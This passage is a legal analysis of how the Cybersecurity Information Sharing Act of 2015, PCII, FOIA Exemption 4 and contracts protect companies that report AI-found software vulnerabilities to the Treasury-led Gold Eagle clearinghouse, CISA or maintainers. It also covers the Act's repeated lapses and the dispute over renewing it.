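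The last main protection limits what regulators can do. No federal, state, tribal or local government may use an indicator or defensive measure that a company provided under the Act to regulate the company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. The ban also covers activities the company carries out under mandatory standards. A bank that reports a flaw in its payment software to the Treasury therefore shouldn't see the report cited in an enforcement case about how it runs that software. Regulators may still use what they learn to write new cybersecurity rules. The meaning of "lawful" is also open to dispute, because a regulator could argue that failing to fix the flaw was itself unlawful.

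Section 1504 also limits how the government uses submissions. Agencies may use them for cybersecurity, to identify threats and vulnerabilities, to deal with specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to protect minors from serious threats. They may also use them to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets. A researcher who found a flaw by probing a system without permission should be concerned that computer fraud is on this list.

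### The designated channel

In the 2015 Act, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to build a single process for receiving indicators by email, web form or automated link. The department certified the process in March 2016, and CISA now runs it. A company that sends the government a finding by one of these means has immunity only if it uses CISA's process or fits an exception.

According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice, CISA's process includes a form on CISA's website, email to CISA, and other CISA programmes that receive information by the same means. The sender doesn't need any special wording to claim protection. The process also includes Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes information between computers, but this would be a bad choice for an unpatched flaw because CISA sends what it receives there to all participants.

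Even the safer options may spread a report further than the sender expects. Section 1504 requires the department to have procedures for automatically passing indicators that arrive through its real-time process to six other parts of government, including the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Department of Defense. Officials can delay this only through controls that the heads of all these bodies have agreed to. Automatic sharing suits stolen passwords and malicious web addresses much better than it suits a serious flaw that has no patch.

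The Act is harder to apply to Gold Eagle because the Treasury leads it and Carnegie Mellon's SEI helped build its intake. K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that giving a report to a university-run platform counts as sharing with the federal government, or that they can skip the designated process and still get the Act's protections. The statute largely resolves both points.

A company that skips the designated process loses its immunity for sharing with the government, but keeps the FOIA exemption, the privilege rule and the limits on regulators. A table in the departments' guidance lists the Treasury and the Department of Defense among the agencies that can receive information on those terms. Under the guidance, the company still has no immunity if another agency receives the report and immediately passes it to Homeland Security, because immunity depends on how the company first shared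 the information.

Whether SEI counts as part of the government is harder to decide. Section 1501 of the U.S. Code defines a federal entity as a department or agency of the United States, or a component of one. Carnegie Mellon is a private nonprofit, and the definition does not include contractors or research centres that the government sponsors. On the plain text, a company that sends a report to SEI is sharing it with another private entity.

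That would help the company qualify for immunity, because private sharing doesn't have to go through a particular channel. But the FOIA exemption and the limits on regulatory use wouldn't apply to SEI's copy until someone passed the information to the government, and the privilege rule wouldn't cover the original disclosure to SEI.

There is also a good argument that SEI receives VINCE reports on CISA's behalf. CERT/CC's reporting form carries the words "Sponsored by CISA". In February, Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that federal officials had approved the VINCE form as a CISA information collection, a step agencies take when they ask the public for information. If a court accepted this argument, a VINCE report would count as sharing with the federal government, and CISA's sponsorship would support treating the form as part of the designated process. However, the departments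 refer to forms "on a CISA website", and the old VINCE form is on CERT/CC's site.

Either way, a company reporting through the old VINCE probably had immunity. It would lose that immunity only if a court treated SEI as the government but its form as outside CISA's process. The new VINCE-NT largely removes this problem because CISA hosts and manages it. A report submitted there fits the departments' description of the designated channel about as closely as a vulnerability report can.

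It remains unclear whether someone who submits findings to Gold Eagle itself has immunity, because that depends on which agency receives them. If CISA does, the sender should have immunity. If the Treasury does, or SEI does on the Treasury's behalf, the sender probably doesn't. SC Media noted that the administration hadn't specified at the launch which agency would run daily operations. CISA later described Gold Eagle as a capability that supports its own disclosure programme, which suggests that CISA will run them. But that is weak evidence for a company to rely on for immunity, particularly when the Treasury manages the clearinghouse.

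The president could fix this and make the White House official's statement about the Act more accurate without new legislation. Section 1504 of the U.S. Code lets him designate a second agency to run a receiving process with the same protections, if he sends Congress a certification and explanation at least 30 days beforehand. The Treasury is eligible, but the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency are not. Neither K&L Gates nor Wiley Rein's lawyers mention such a designation for Gold Eagle.

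### The two exceptions

A company can keep its immunity while dealing directly with another agency in two situations.

One exception covers follow-up conversations. Once a company has properly shared an indicator, it can discuss it with any federal agency to describe the threat or develop a defensive measure. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice read this as requiring an earlier report through CISA's process or to the company's own regulator. So a company could report a flaw to CISA and then discuss a patch with Gold Eagle's engineers at the Treasury. If it talked to the Treasury first, it would have no immunity for that first conversation.

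The other exception covers a regulated company's communications with its federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat, and it requires no earlier report. National banks have only a weak argument for using it. Their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is a bureau of the Treasury, but the Treasury team running a clearinghouse is not their supervisor. The exception also refers to a "threat" rather than a vulnerability, so a flaw in someone else's library that nobody has attacked may not qualify. A bank would do better to send the report to CISA.

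A company that reports in person could also argue that the designated-process rule doesn't apply, because the rule covers email, electronic media, web forms and automated links, but not a finding that an engineer explains in a meeting. The departments don't accept this, as they recognise only CISA's process and the two exceptions. The argument might be worth raising in court, but a company shouldn't rely on it.

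### A hypothetical: 500 findings in one library

Suppose an AI developer runs its model on an open-source library and gets 500 findings. Of these, 430 are vulnerabilities, 50 are bugs with no effect on security, and 20 are mistakes that the developer hasn't yet spotted. The developer has written working exploits for 60 of the vulnerabilities and patches for 40. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the Act is in force.

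The 430 vulnerabilities and the 60 exploits are indicators, and the 40 patches are defensive measures. The 50 ordinary bugs are neither, so the developer should send them to the maintainers separately. Whether the 20 mistakes qualify is uncertain, as described earlier. They shouldn't disqualify the rest of the batch, because Congress wrote the definitions and the duty to remove personal information to apply to each indicator individually. Before sending anything, the developer runs a filter to remove contributors' names and email addresses, cuts the model's transcripts down to what a reader needs, and marks the reports as proprietary.

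What it gets in return depends on where the qualifying material goes.

| Protection | CISA's form, email or VINCE-NT | CERT/CC's own VINCE | Treasury-run intake | Maintainers directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immunity for sharing | Yes | Probably | No, unless an exception applies | Yes |
| FOIA exemption | Yes | For the government's copy | Yes | None under the Act's federal rule |
| Privilege preserved | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
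| Limits on regulatory use | Yes | Once the government receives it | Yes | No |
| Antitrust exemption | Only for exchanges between companies | Yes, if SEI counts as private | Only for exchanges between companies | Yes |

If the developer submits its report through CISA, it gets every protection it could need. If a company that sells products containing the library sues, claiming that the report led to an attack, the court must dismiss the case. CISA must refuse a journalist's FOIA request for the exploits. If the developer later discusses the findings with the Treasury, the follow-up exception applies as long as the discussion is about describing the threat or fixing the flaws.

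If the developer submits through CERT/CC's VINCE, it probably has immunity, for one of the two reasons given above. Its main problem is privilege. To keep privilege over any findings that came from work its lawyers commissioned, it would have to persuade a court that SEI received them for CISA. The developer could avoid that argument by using VINCE-NT, which it must do anyway if it wants CISA to act.

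If the developer submitted the report through a Treasury-run intake, it would face the same lawsuit without the right to a prompt dismissal under section 1505. It could still win, because the plaintiff would need a legal claim and proof that the report caused the harm, and Congress left the ordinary defences in place. But the developer would have to pay lawyers to argue all this, the expense that immunity is supposed to spare it.

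Going directly to the maintainers gives the developer immunity and the antitrust exemption. The missing protections matter less than the table suggests, because the government has no copy that anyone could request or a regulator could use. The method of delivery matters more. If the developer emails the findings privately and asks the maintainers to keep them secret until a fix is ready, it meets the Act's conditions. A developer that posts them on the project's public bug tracker probably has no immunity, because it has made no effort to keep them from attackers. The same applies when maintainers are in other countries, unless one of them is acting for a foreign government, which the Act excludes.

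The developer can send the findings to CISA and the maintainers on the same day and claim the protections that go with each transmission, because the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice treat each one as a separate act of sharing. The developer should wait until CISA has the report before sending anything to the Treasury.

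## Who holds the submissions and what else keeps them confidential

The 2015 Act does not cover some of what a company might give Gold Eagle, such as its scanning plans. For those, a company has to rely on other laws or a contract, and it needs to know who can read the material. In the summer, that seemed to be Carnegie Mellon's SEI, whose legal status K&L Gates found mostly reassuring.

### SEI as custodian

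SEI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run body that does long-term work for a government sponsor. Under the federal purchasing rule, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC meets a special research need that the government's own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as effectively. To do so, it gets more access than a normal contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data. A rewrite of the rules, *FAR Part 35* (2025), puts them in Subpart 35.4, so newer documents may cite them by different numbers.

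In return, the centre must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and generally not compete with private industry. K&L Gates argued that these limits let companies share sensitive data without fear that a competitor will exploit it. Because SEI doesn't sell rival products, a software maker has less reason to hesitate before describing an unpatched flaw to it.

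That argument is sound for commercial misuse. The firm's claim that the administration deliberately chose SEI for its legal structure is less convincing. CISA was already using VINCE, and the White House had to build Gold Eagle from existing resources, so officials may simply have used what was there. The purchasing rules also give a submitter little to enforce, because they govern SEI's contract with the government, and a company that uploads a report isn't a party to it.

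K&L Gates had three concerns of its own, the first being how the Treasury can give SEI work. The Department of War sponsors SEI, so the Treasury is a "nonsponsor", which FindLaw's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* defines as an organisation that funds specific work without being party to the sponsoring agreement. A nonsponsor needs the sponsor's permission and has to supply supporting documents, according to SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-3*, a summary of the rule. K&L Gates added that the work must not be otherwise available from the private sector. This could be a problem because several private groups began coordinating AI-found flaws this summer. The government could answer that none of them coordinates across the whole industry, as CERT/CC does.

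The Treasury could avoid the problem by having the Department of War order the work or by relying on CISA's existing arrangement for VINCE. Officials haven't said which route they took. The choice matters to submitters because the agreement behind the work probably determines which agency controls the data and can demand copies.

K&L Gates also advised submitters to find out what SEI's staff can see. Analysts have to read a report to coordinate it. CERT/CC explained in an older FAQ that VINCE relies on account controls and HTTPS and doesn't require PGP. HTTPS encrypts a message on its way to the server, whereas PGP encrypts the message itself so that only someone with the right key can read it. The confidentiality of a VINCE case therefore depends on who can access it and who administers the server. Finders who prefer PGP can use CERT/CC's reporting form to ask for encrypted email.

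The last concern is SEI's duty to make "full disclosure of its affairs" to its sponsor, the Department of War. The phrase most naturally refers to SEI's projects, finances and possible conflicts, not to every vulnerability report it holds. But K&L Gates warned that the duty could interact in complex ways with submitters' expectations of confidentiality. Some companies would object to sharing an unpatched flaw with the department because it includes the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones. Avoiding SEI wouldn't necessarily help them, since the 2015 Act already provides for CISA to pass indicators to the department.

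In September, CISA moved to VINCE-NT, which it runs itself, making all three concerns less pressing for new reports. Poireault (2026) reported in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that CISA planned to transfer active cases over the following weeks, and that a coordinator would tell the people involved when theirs would move. Inactive cases stay on the old system, and CISA expects them to remain available there "for the foreseeable future", according to French. A case can become inactive without anyone fixing the flaw, so SEI may hold details of unpatched vulnerabilities for years. It's still unclear who hosts Gold Eagle's own intake.

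### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

K&L Gates told companies to look separately at Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), a programme that CISA runs under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. That law has no expiry date.

Anyone may submit information, including a company that operates no infrastructure. The information must concern the security of critical infrastructure or of a system that supports it, which by law can be a software program, and it can't be customarily public. A flaw in a software library that runs electricity substations should qualify, but one in a video game wouldn't. The submission must also be voluntary, which excludes anything an agency has used its legal powers to demand.

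This definition is broader than the 2015 Act's in one respect, because it includes any "planned or past assessment" of how vulnerable a system is. The 2015 Act probably doesn't protect a bank's list of the code it intends to scan, but the list has a good chance of qualifying as PCII if the code supports the bank's payment systems. An unconfirmed finding also has a good chance, because the definition covers estimates of vulnerability.

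The company must attach a written statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection under the 2002 law. CISA's regulations also require a signed statement that identifies the submitter and certifies that the information isn't customarily public. If an engineer explains the flaw in a meeting, the company can send the written statement soon afterwards.

CISA's PCII office then validates the submission by checking whether it meets these legal requirements. It doesn't test whether the reported flaw is real. The office treats the material as protected from the moment it arrives, and marks it as PCII if it meets the requirements. If something is missing, the office gives the submitter 30 days to correct or explain the submission. It also asks what to do with the material if the submission still fails, and the submitter can choose to have it destroyed.

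If a company completes these steps, federal agencies can't release the material under FOIA, and state and local governments can't release it under their own disclosure laws. Regulators can't use it against the company without the company's written consent. Nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without that consent, provided the company submitted it in good faith. A plaintiff can still obtain the same facts from the company's own files. Officials may use the material in criminal investigations and give it to Congress.

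The main difficulty for Gold Eagle is that the 2002 law protects a submission only if it goes to the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA's PCII office or someone the office has designated to receive it. A report sent to the Treasury or SEI doesn't qualify merely because CISA helps run the clearinghouse. The White House didn't mention PCII in its launch release, and K&L Gates didn't identify any arrangement connecting the two programmes.

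PCII is also better suited to secrets than to bug reports. The programme restricts information to trained people who need it for their work, but a vulnerability report is useless until it reaches whoever maintains the software. The company could consent in writing to that transfer, but dividing the material would be neater. The bank could report the flaw through VINCE-NT and send the PCII office the facts that only the government needs, such as which of the bank's payment systems run the library.

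### The FOIA exemption for commercial information

If neither the 2015 Act nor PCII applies, a company can rely on Exemption 4, FOIA's exemption for confidential business information. It covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that comes from outside the government and is privileged or confidential. The exemption is available whichever federal agency holds the record, including the Treasury.

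In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary, which matters for Gold Eagle because it opened without published confidentiality terms. A company could argue that the assurance was implied, because nobody reports an unpatched flaw expecting the government to publish it at once. This seems a good argument, but an explicit assurance on the submission form would be better.

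It may be harder to show that the information is commercial. A software maker clearly has a commercial interest in a flaw in its own product, but a volunteer who reports a bug in a free library may have none. An AI developer reporting a flaw in someone else's code is somewhere in between, though it could point to the value of the scanning methods its report reveals.

Agencies generally have to notify a company and let it object before they release material it has marked as confidential. The company can then sue to prevent the release. Marking each report is therefore worth the small effort, even for a company that expects the 2015 Act to apply.

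### Contracts and terms of use

Under FOIA, an agency must release a record that no exemption covers, even if an official has agreed in writing to keep it secret. A written promise still helps a company meet the Supreme Court's test, and it can settle matters that the statutes leave open. It could limit which SEI analysts and government engineers may read a report, restrict what SEI passes to the Department of War, and require everyone to delete working exploits after a fix.

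Contracts are particularly useful with SEI and other private bodies, whose own files FOIA generally doesn't cover. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that contract terms or terms of use may govern confidentiality in disclosure schemes run by industry. For Gold Eagle, the paper suggests either a participation contract or "other policies established by the Administration". A policy would be the weaker choice, because officials can change it and a company may have no way to enforce it. Charfoos and colleagues advise companies to work out which contractual or confidentiality safeguards they need before sharing. A large AI developer has some power to negotiate these safeguards, but a small utility or a volunteer maintainer will probably have to accept whatever the form offers.

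A contract binds only those who sign it. If the Treasury agrees not to give a bank's report to regulators and the report gets out anyway, the bank has a complaint against the Treasury but may not be able to stop a state regulator from using the report. A court can also order the Treasury or the bank to produce the report, though a judge may limit who sees it.

| Protection | Public release | Regulatory use | Civil suits |
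| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCII | Blocks release under federal, state and local disclosure laws | Blocks use against the submitter without its consent | Blocks direct use of the submission without consent; the company's own files remain available |
| FOIA Exemption 4 | Lets a federal agency withhold the report if it is commercial and confidential | No limit | No limit |
| Contract or terms of use | Helps to show confidentiality but can't override FOIA | Limits only the agencies that agree to it | Doesn't defeat a court order |

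PCII is the strongest of these protections for an infrastructure operator worried about its regulator. Exemption 4 and a short confidentiality agreement may be enough for an AI developer that only wants to keep exploits away from journalists and competitors, and would involve much less paperwork.

### The risk of theft

None of these protections prevents theft. Katie Moussouris warned in Luta Security's post that gathering unpatched vulnerabilities together creates a convenient target. She told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers had little reason to hack more than a thousand software projects and companies if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

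A thief who broke into Gold Eagle would get a list of flaws that government experts had already checked and ranked by importance, possibly with working exploits attached. That list would be valuable even to attackers whose own AI models can find many of the same flaws. Slow patching makes it more valuable, because each flaw stays useful until someone fixes it.

The Treasury has had serious breaches. On 24 November 2026 its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, announced that someone had gained access to "a limited subset of its systems". FinCEN took some systems offline and extended deadlines for firms that couldn't file. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and CISA joined the investigation, and that investigators had found no evidence that the intruder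 had reached FinCEN's databases of bank reports or company owners. Nothing in that account connects the breach to Gold Eagle, but the breach is a bad sign for a department that is asking companies for details of their unpatched software.

Companies may respond to a breach by sharing less information, as two banks did in 2025. Hackers had spent more than a year and a half inside the systems of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, and exposed more than 148,000 private messages containing sensitive information about financial institutions. Finextra reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon cut back their electronic sharing with the OCC immediately after the breach became known, even though they had a legal duty to give their supervisor information. They have no such duty to Gold Eagle and could stop sending it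 reports.

Four financial trade associations then wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, asking the Treasury to hold agencies to the same security standards as private companies, collect only the data it needs, and avoid centralising sensitive information. A clearinghouse can follow the first two requests, but it has to centralise at least some information to recognise when two companies have found the same flaw.

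Moving cases from SEI to CISA doesn't obviously make them safer. In July, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on CISA's review of an incident in which a contractor left dozens of the agency's internal credentials in a public GitHub repository for almost six months. One file contained administrator credentials for three government cloud servers. CISA found no misuse of the credentials outside the agency and no loss of mission-critical data, according to a summary by the security company Aviatrix. This seems lucky, since anyone who found the repository could have copied the credentials.

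Officials have described only general safeguards for Gold Eagle. Besides the planned system for distributing vulnerabilities without leaks, Sean Cairncross promised "secure sharing" through the coordination hub, as The Record reported at the launch. CISA has since advertised better tools for secure communication and file sharing in VINCE-NT. SC Media asked CISA for details of the security improvements but had received no answer when it published French's article.

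Financial regulators gave Congress somewhat fuller answers about their own systems on 1 December, a week after the FinCEN announcement. Comptroller Jonathan Gould said the OCC had hired a new information security chief, was looking critically at its public-facing portals and drew on the Treasury's cybersecurity resources, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026). Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the administration's regulators were taking the threat seriously enough.

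Moussouris advises the operators to check every request for access, even from inside the network, restrict who can see what, and plan for a breach. Companies can reduce their own exposure by sending less. For example, a finder could describe the flaw in its first report and keep the working exploit until an analyst asks for it. This would slow validation, since a demonstration is often the quickest way to confirm a flaw, but a short delay may be worth it for a serious flaw in widely used software.

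## The expiry of the 2015 Act and the dispute over renewing it

The 2015 Act's protections depend on its being in force. Congress has let it lapse twice since September 2025, and it will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. The law firms that wrote about Gold Eagle in the summer warned that the Act would expire on 30 September, but Congress has since moved that date.

### Two lapses and three extensions

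Congress gave the Act an expiry date because of concerns about the powers it granted, according to Lawfare (2025). Privacy was one of the main concerns in 2015. Recent inspector general reviews haven't found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), updated in May.

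The Act first expired on 30 September 2025, during a fight over government funding. Congress's record of *Public Law 119-37* (2025) shows that on 19 September the House passed the bill that eventually revived the Act, but the bill failed in the Senate that day and again on 30 September. The government shut down, and the Act stayed out of force until President Trump signed an amended version of the bill on 12 November. That extension lasted until 30 January 2026. Congress missed the new deadline by a few days, and on 3 February Trump signed another extension, to 30 September 2026.

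Congress then acted a month early. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated 2 August, changed the Act's end date to 11 December. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* reported that the House approved the stopgap funding bill on 1 September. The bill became law in time to prevent a third lapse.

The lapse dates below come from CISA's guidance, as reported in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

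| Dates | Status of the Act | How the period ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | The original term ran out |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | Trump signed an extension to 30 January |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | The extension ran out |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | Trump signed an extension to 30 September |
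| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force, after the stopgap moved the end date from 30 September | Expires on 11 December unless Congress acts |

Both times, the Act lapsed because Congress missed a funding deadline. Congress never voted to end it. The current stopgap also funds federal agencies only through 11 December, so the Act would probably lapse again if Congress missed that deadline too.

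### Rand Paul's condition

A long-term renewal has support in both parties and both chambers. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Paul told Roll Call in October that he would support a long-term renewal if Congress adopted an amendment he has had "for over two years". He said the amendment would make it illegal for the government to restrict speech by, for example, sending the FBI to threaten Twitter or Facebook (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

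Paul's concern comes from CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how social media companies moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that these efforts infringed free speech and said they had ended.

Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency, since both go by the initials CISA. Peters is right that they are separate: the Act covers technical information about threats and flaws, and it gives officials no power over what people post online. But Paul can know this and still want the amendment, because he wants a rule on how officials deal with technology companies, and a popular bill about how the two exchange information gives him a chance to get one. The dispute leaves companies working under short extensions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine said in its alert *Congress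 Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that the run of brief renewals and lapses made it hard for companies to know whether they could rely on the Act.

Supporters of a "clean" renewal want Congress to change only the end date. Peters and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have pushed for a clean ten-year extension, and senior Trump administration cyber officials have also asked for a straightforward extension. In *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, Brown (2026) credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that targeted US telecommunications networks. During the 2025 shutdown, Peters also introduced a second bill that would have made immunity retroactive to cover the lapse.

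Others also want to update the Act. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, has a bill that would renew it through 2035 with some changes. His committee approved the bill unanimously in September 2025, but by October 2026 the full House had not voted on it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text while lawmakers work on a version for AI. He wants the definitions to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another model on its answers.

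Gold Eagle needs that update less than AI developers do, because the current definitions already cover confirmed software flaws. A more important change for Gold Eagle would be to require some companies, such as cybersecurity firms or infrastructure operators, to share threat information, an option the Congressional Research Service listed.

### The industry letter and the defence bill

On 1 November, 35 business groups, led by the Business Roundtable, wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees, asking them to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence authorization bill. The signatories included the Chamber of Commerce and groups from aviation, telecommunications and technology. They argued that advanced AI can find and exploit flaws "at machine speed", so defenders have to share information quickly, and that this speed "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015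 provides" (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

The annual defence bill is a promising way to extend the Act because a president has signed one every year for decades. The House passed its version on 22 July with an extension through 2035, ten years after the Act's original expiry. The Senate's version, which failed a procedural vote on 14 July, has no extension. Paul has objected to earlier attempts to extend the Act through the defence bill.

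Bureaucracy Times reported that, as of 23 November 2026, the standoff continued and Congress had not extended the Act past 11 December. The defence bill often passes at the end of the year or early in the next, so even a deal could come too late to prevent a lapse. Another short extension in a funding bill seems most likely, because Congress has already done this three times despite Paul's objections.

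If this Congress does not pass a long renewal before the new one meets in January, the current bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Peters is retiring, and Paul may no longer chair the committee. A company planning a submission after 11 December should first check whether Congress has changed the Act's end date.

### Submissions before and after the deadline

Subsection (a) of the sunset clause, in the U.S. Code's *Effective period*, sets the date on which the Act ends. Subsection (b) keeps the Act's provisions in effect for any action it authorised that occurred before it expired, and for information obtained through such an action.

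A bank that reports a flaw through CISA's process on 11 December, the last day the Act is in force, permanently keeps the Act's protections for that report. If a customer sues the bank in 2028 for sharing it, the court must still dismiss the case. CISA must still refuse a FOIA request for the report, and regulators still can't use it against the bank. The Act's limits on what the government may do with the report also continue to apply.

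If the bank sends the same report on 12 December and Congress hasn't acted, it has none of these protections. It also loses the Act's protection for legal privilege and its override of conflicting laws. If it coordinates its scanning with another bank, both lose the antitrust exemption for anything they do from that day on. The bank would have to rely instead on PCII, FOIA's general exemption for commercial information, or a contract.

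Many cases will straddle the deadline, because a flaw can take months to fix. If the bank describes the flaw on 10 December and an analyst asks for a working exploit on 14 December, the Act protects the description but probably not the exploit, since sending it is a new act of sharing. Near the deadline, companies that hold exploits back to limit what a thief could steal have to weigh that precaution against the loss of legal protection.

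The software's maker has less certain protection if CISA passes it the bank's report on 15 December. The report stays protected from FOIA requests because CISA obtained it before the Act expired. But the maker would receive it after the expiry, and so may have no immunity for receiving it. The maker could argue that subsection (b) protects the information wherever it goes. The wording allows that reading but doesn't require it.

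A company that found a flaw in November but waited until mid-December to report it could argue that it obtained the finding through monitoring that the Act authorised. This argument is weaker because the Act authorises companies to monitor their own computer systems, or other people's with consent, which doesn't obviously cover running an AI model over public source code.

Congress could later cover the gap with a retroactive renewal, but it is unclear whether it did so for the earlier lapses. Brown wrote that the February law renewed the Act "retroactively" from 30 September 2025. The Act's wording supports this, because Congress replaced the old end date with a new one, and the Act now reads as though it had never lapsed. In the November law, *H. R. 5371*, Congress also specified that the extension of an unrelated provision "shall not apply retroactively", but set no such limit for the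 Act.

However, CISA's guidance treats both lapses as gaps in protection, and Peters thought explicit language on retroactive immunity was worth putting in a bill. Courts generally presume that a law doesn't apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. To be protected, a company that shares information during a lapse would therefore need Congress to renew the Act and a judge to interpret the renewal as covering the lapse.

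### What a lapse would do to Gold Eagle

In July, The Record reported that a senior White House official had warned that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act weren't renewed. Gold Eagle's legal basis is Trump's order, which would survive a lapse, and its systems could probably keep running. When the Act was about to expire in 2025, CISA said it would keep its automated platform for sharing threat information online, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025). The official was more plausibly predicting that companies would become less willing to submit findings.

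The earlier lapses provide only thin evidence for that prediction, and Gold Eagle has never operated during one. The Cipher Brief reported experts' warnings that information sharing between companies and the government could fall by as much as 80 percent, but the accounts written after the lapses don't describe a collapse. Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, said that sharing continued during the first lapse but that companies had to reassess their risks. In November 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported fears that the government was receiving less information, and noted that businesses that had stopped sharing might not resume for an extension of only two months.

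Daniel, who runs an organisation whose members share this kind of information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in the year without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. He had also seen fewer alerts from CISA, but attributed this to cuts in staff and funding.

His experience is only partly reassuring for Gold Eagle, because the members of his alliance had already decided to share and had established ways of doing it. Gold Eagle has to persuade companies to give a new clearinghouse details of unpatched flaws, and these companies are more like the newcomers he was worried about. Experts raised a similar concern with the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which published a report on AI and cybersecurity on 20 November. They said uncertainty about liability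 was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily, Bureaucracy Times reported.

A lapse would affect some participants much more than others. An AI developer reporting a bug in a free software library runs a fairly small risk of a lawsuit, and Anthropic has publicly pledged to take part. A bank has more to lose, because its regulators could use a new report against it. Companies that coordinate their scanning would lose their antitrust exemption, although a 2014 statement on sharing by federal antitrust officials would give them some reassurance. A company that uses a Treasury-run intake probably has no immunity to lose, but it would lose the Act's FOIA exemption and the Act's limits on regulators.

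The length of the lapse would also matter. A company could reasonably hold a routine report through a three-day lapse like February's. Holding a report of a serious flaw through a six-week lapse like the one in 2025 would be dangerous, because attackers with similar AI models might find the flaw in the meantime. The company could report the flaw directly to the software's maintainers, but it would have no immunity under the Act for that either.

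## Regulatory and legal risks for those who report or receive vulnerabilities

While the 2015 Act is in force, it protects a company for sharing a flaw, but gives much less protection for leaving the flaw unfixed, breaking a contract by reporting it, or finding it by entering someone else's computer without permission. Pape reported in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) that, two days after Gold Eagle's launch, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that submitting vulnerabilities to it could expose a bank to regulatory action or lawsuits. That is true, but reporting a flaw usually adds little to the risk a company already runs by knowing about it and not fixing it.

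### What regulators can do with a report

Federal bank regulators already look at how quickly a bank fixes flaws and how well it supervises its software suppliers, and a vulnerability report can give them evidence on both. If a bank tells CISA that a flaw has been in its payment software for two years, an examiner may ask why nobody noticed sooner.

The main protection is the Act's ban on using submissions to regulate lawful activities. The ban (6 U.S.C. § 1504) covers the activities of "any non-Federal entity", so it also protects other banks that run the same software. But it applies only to information provided by someone outside the federal government. If Gold Eagle's own search finds a flaw, the ban doesn't clearly apply, and examiners could ask every bank running the software what it did about the flaw.

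Regulators can also get the same facts in other ways. Section 1507 of the U.S. Code (*Construction and preemption*) preserves every other legal requirement to give the government information. An examiner can therefore demand the bank's scan results and its list of unfixed flaws, which will include the one it reported. If the examiner asked for them because of the submission, the bank could argue that following up a lead counts as using the submission. That seems a fair reading of the text, but the bank would have to prove that the submission prompted the request.

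A smaller protection helps companies with a case pending before a federal agency. Agencies often restrict private contact with the officials deciding a case, but section 1504 exempts submissions from those restrictions, so a power company in a contested rate case can report a flaw without violating them.

Banks may also worry that regulators will expect them to take part. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggested in July that federal bank regulators might eventually see participation, or at least attention to the clearinghouse's information, as consistent with sound risk management. Regulators are more likely to expect banks to pay attention to the information than to participate, because an examiner can reasonably ask what a bank did with a warning about its own software.

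Penalising a bank for staying out would be harder to justify. Under section 1507, the Act doesn't make anyone liable for choosing not to share. It also doesn't let federal agencies demand information, or make a contract or grant depend on a company's contributions. These clauses limit only what the Act authorises, so a regulator could still rely on powers from another law. But in September the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) described Gold Eagle as "substantially scaled back", which makes it a less likely basis for a new regulatory standard.

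### How a report or an alert becomes evidence

Customers who sue after a breach often claim negligence. They have to show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it, and harmed them as a result. Proof that the company knew about the flaw makes that failure much easier to show.

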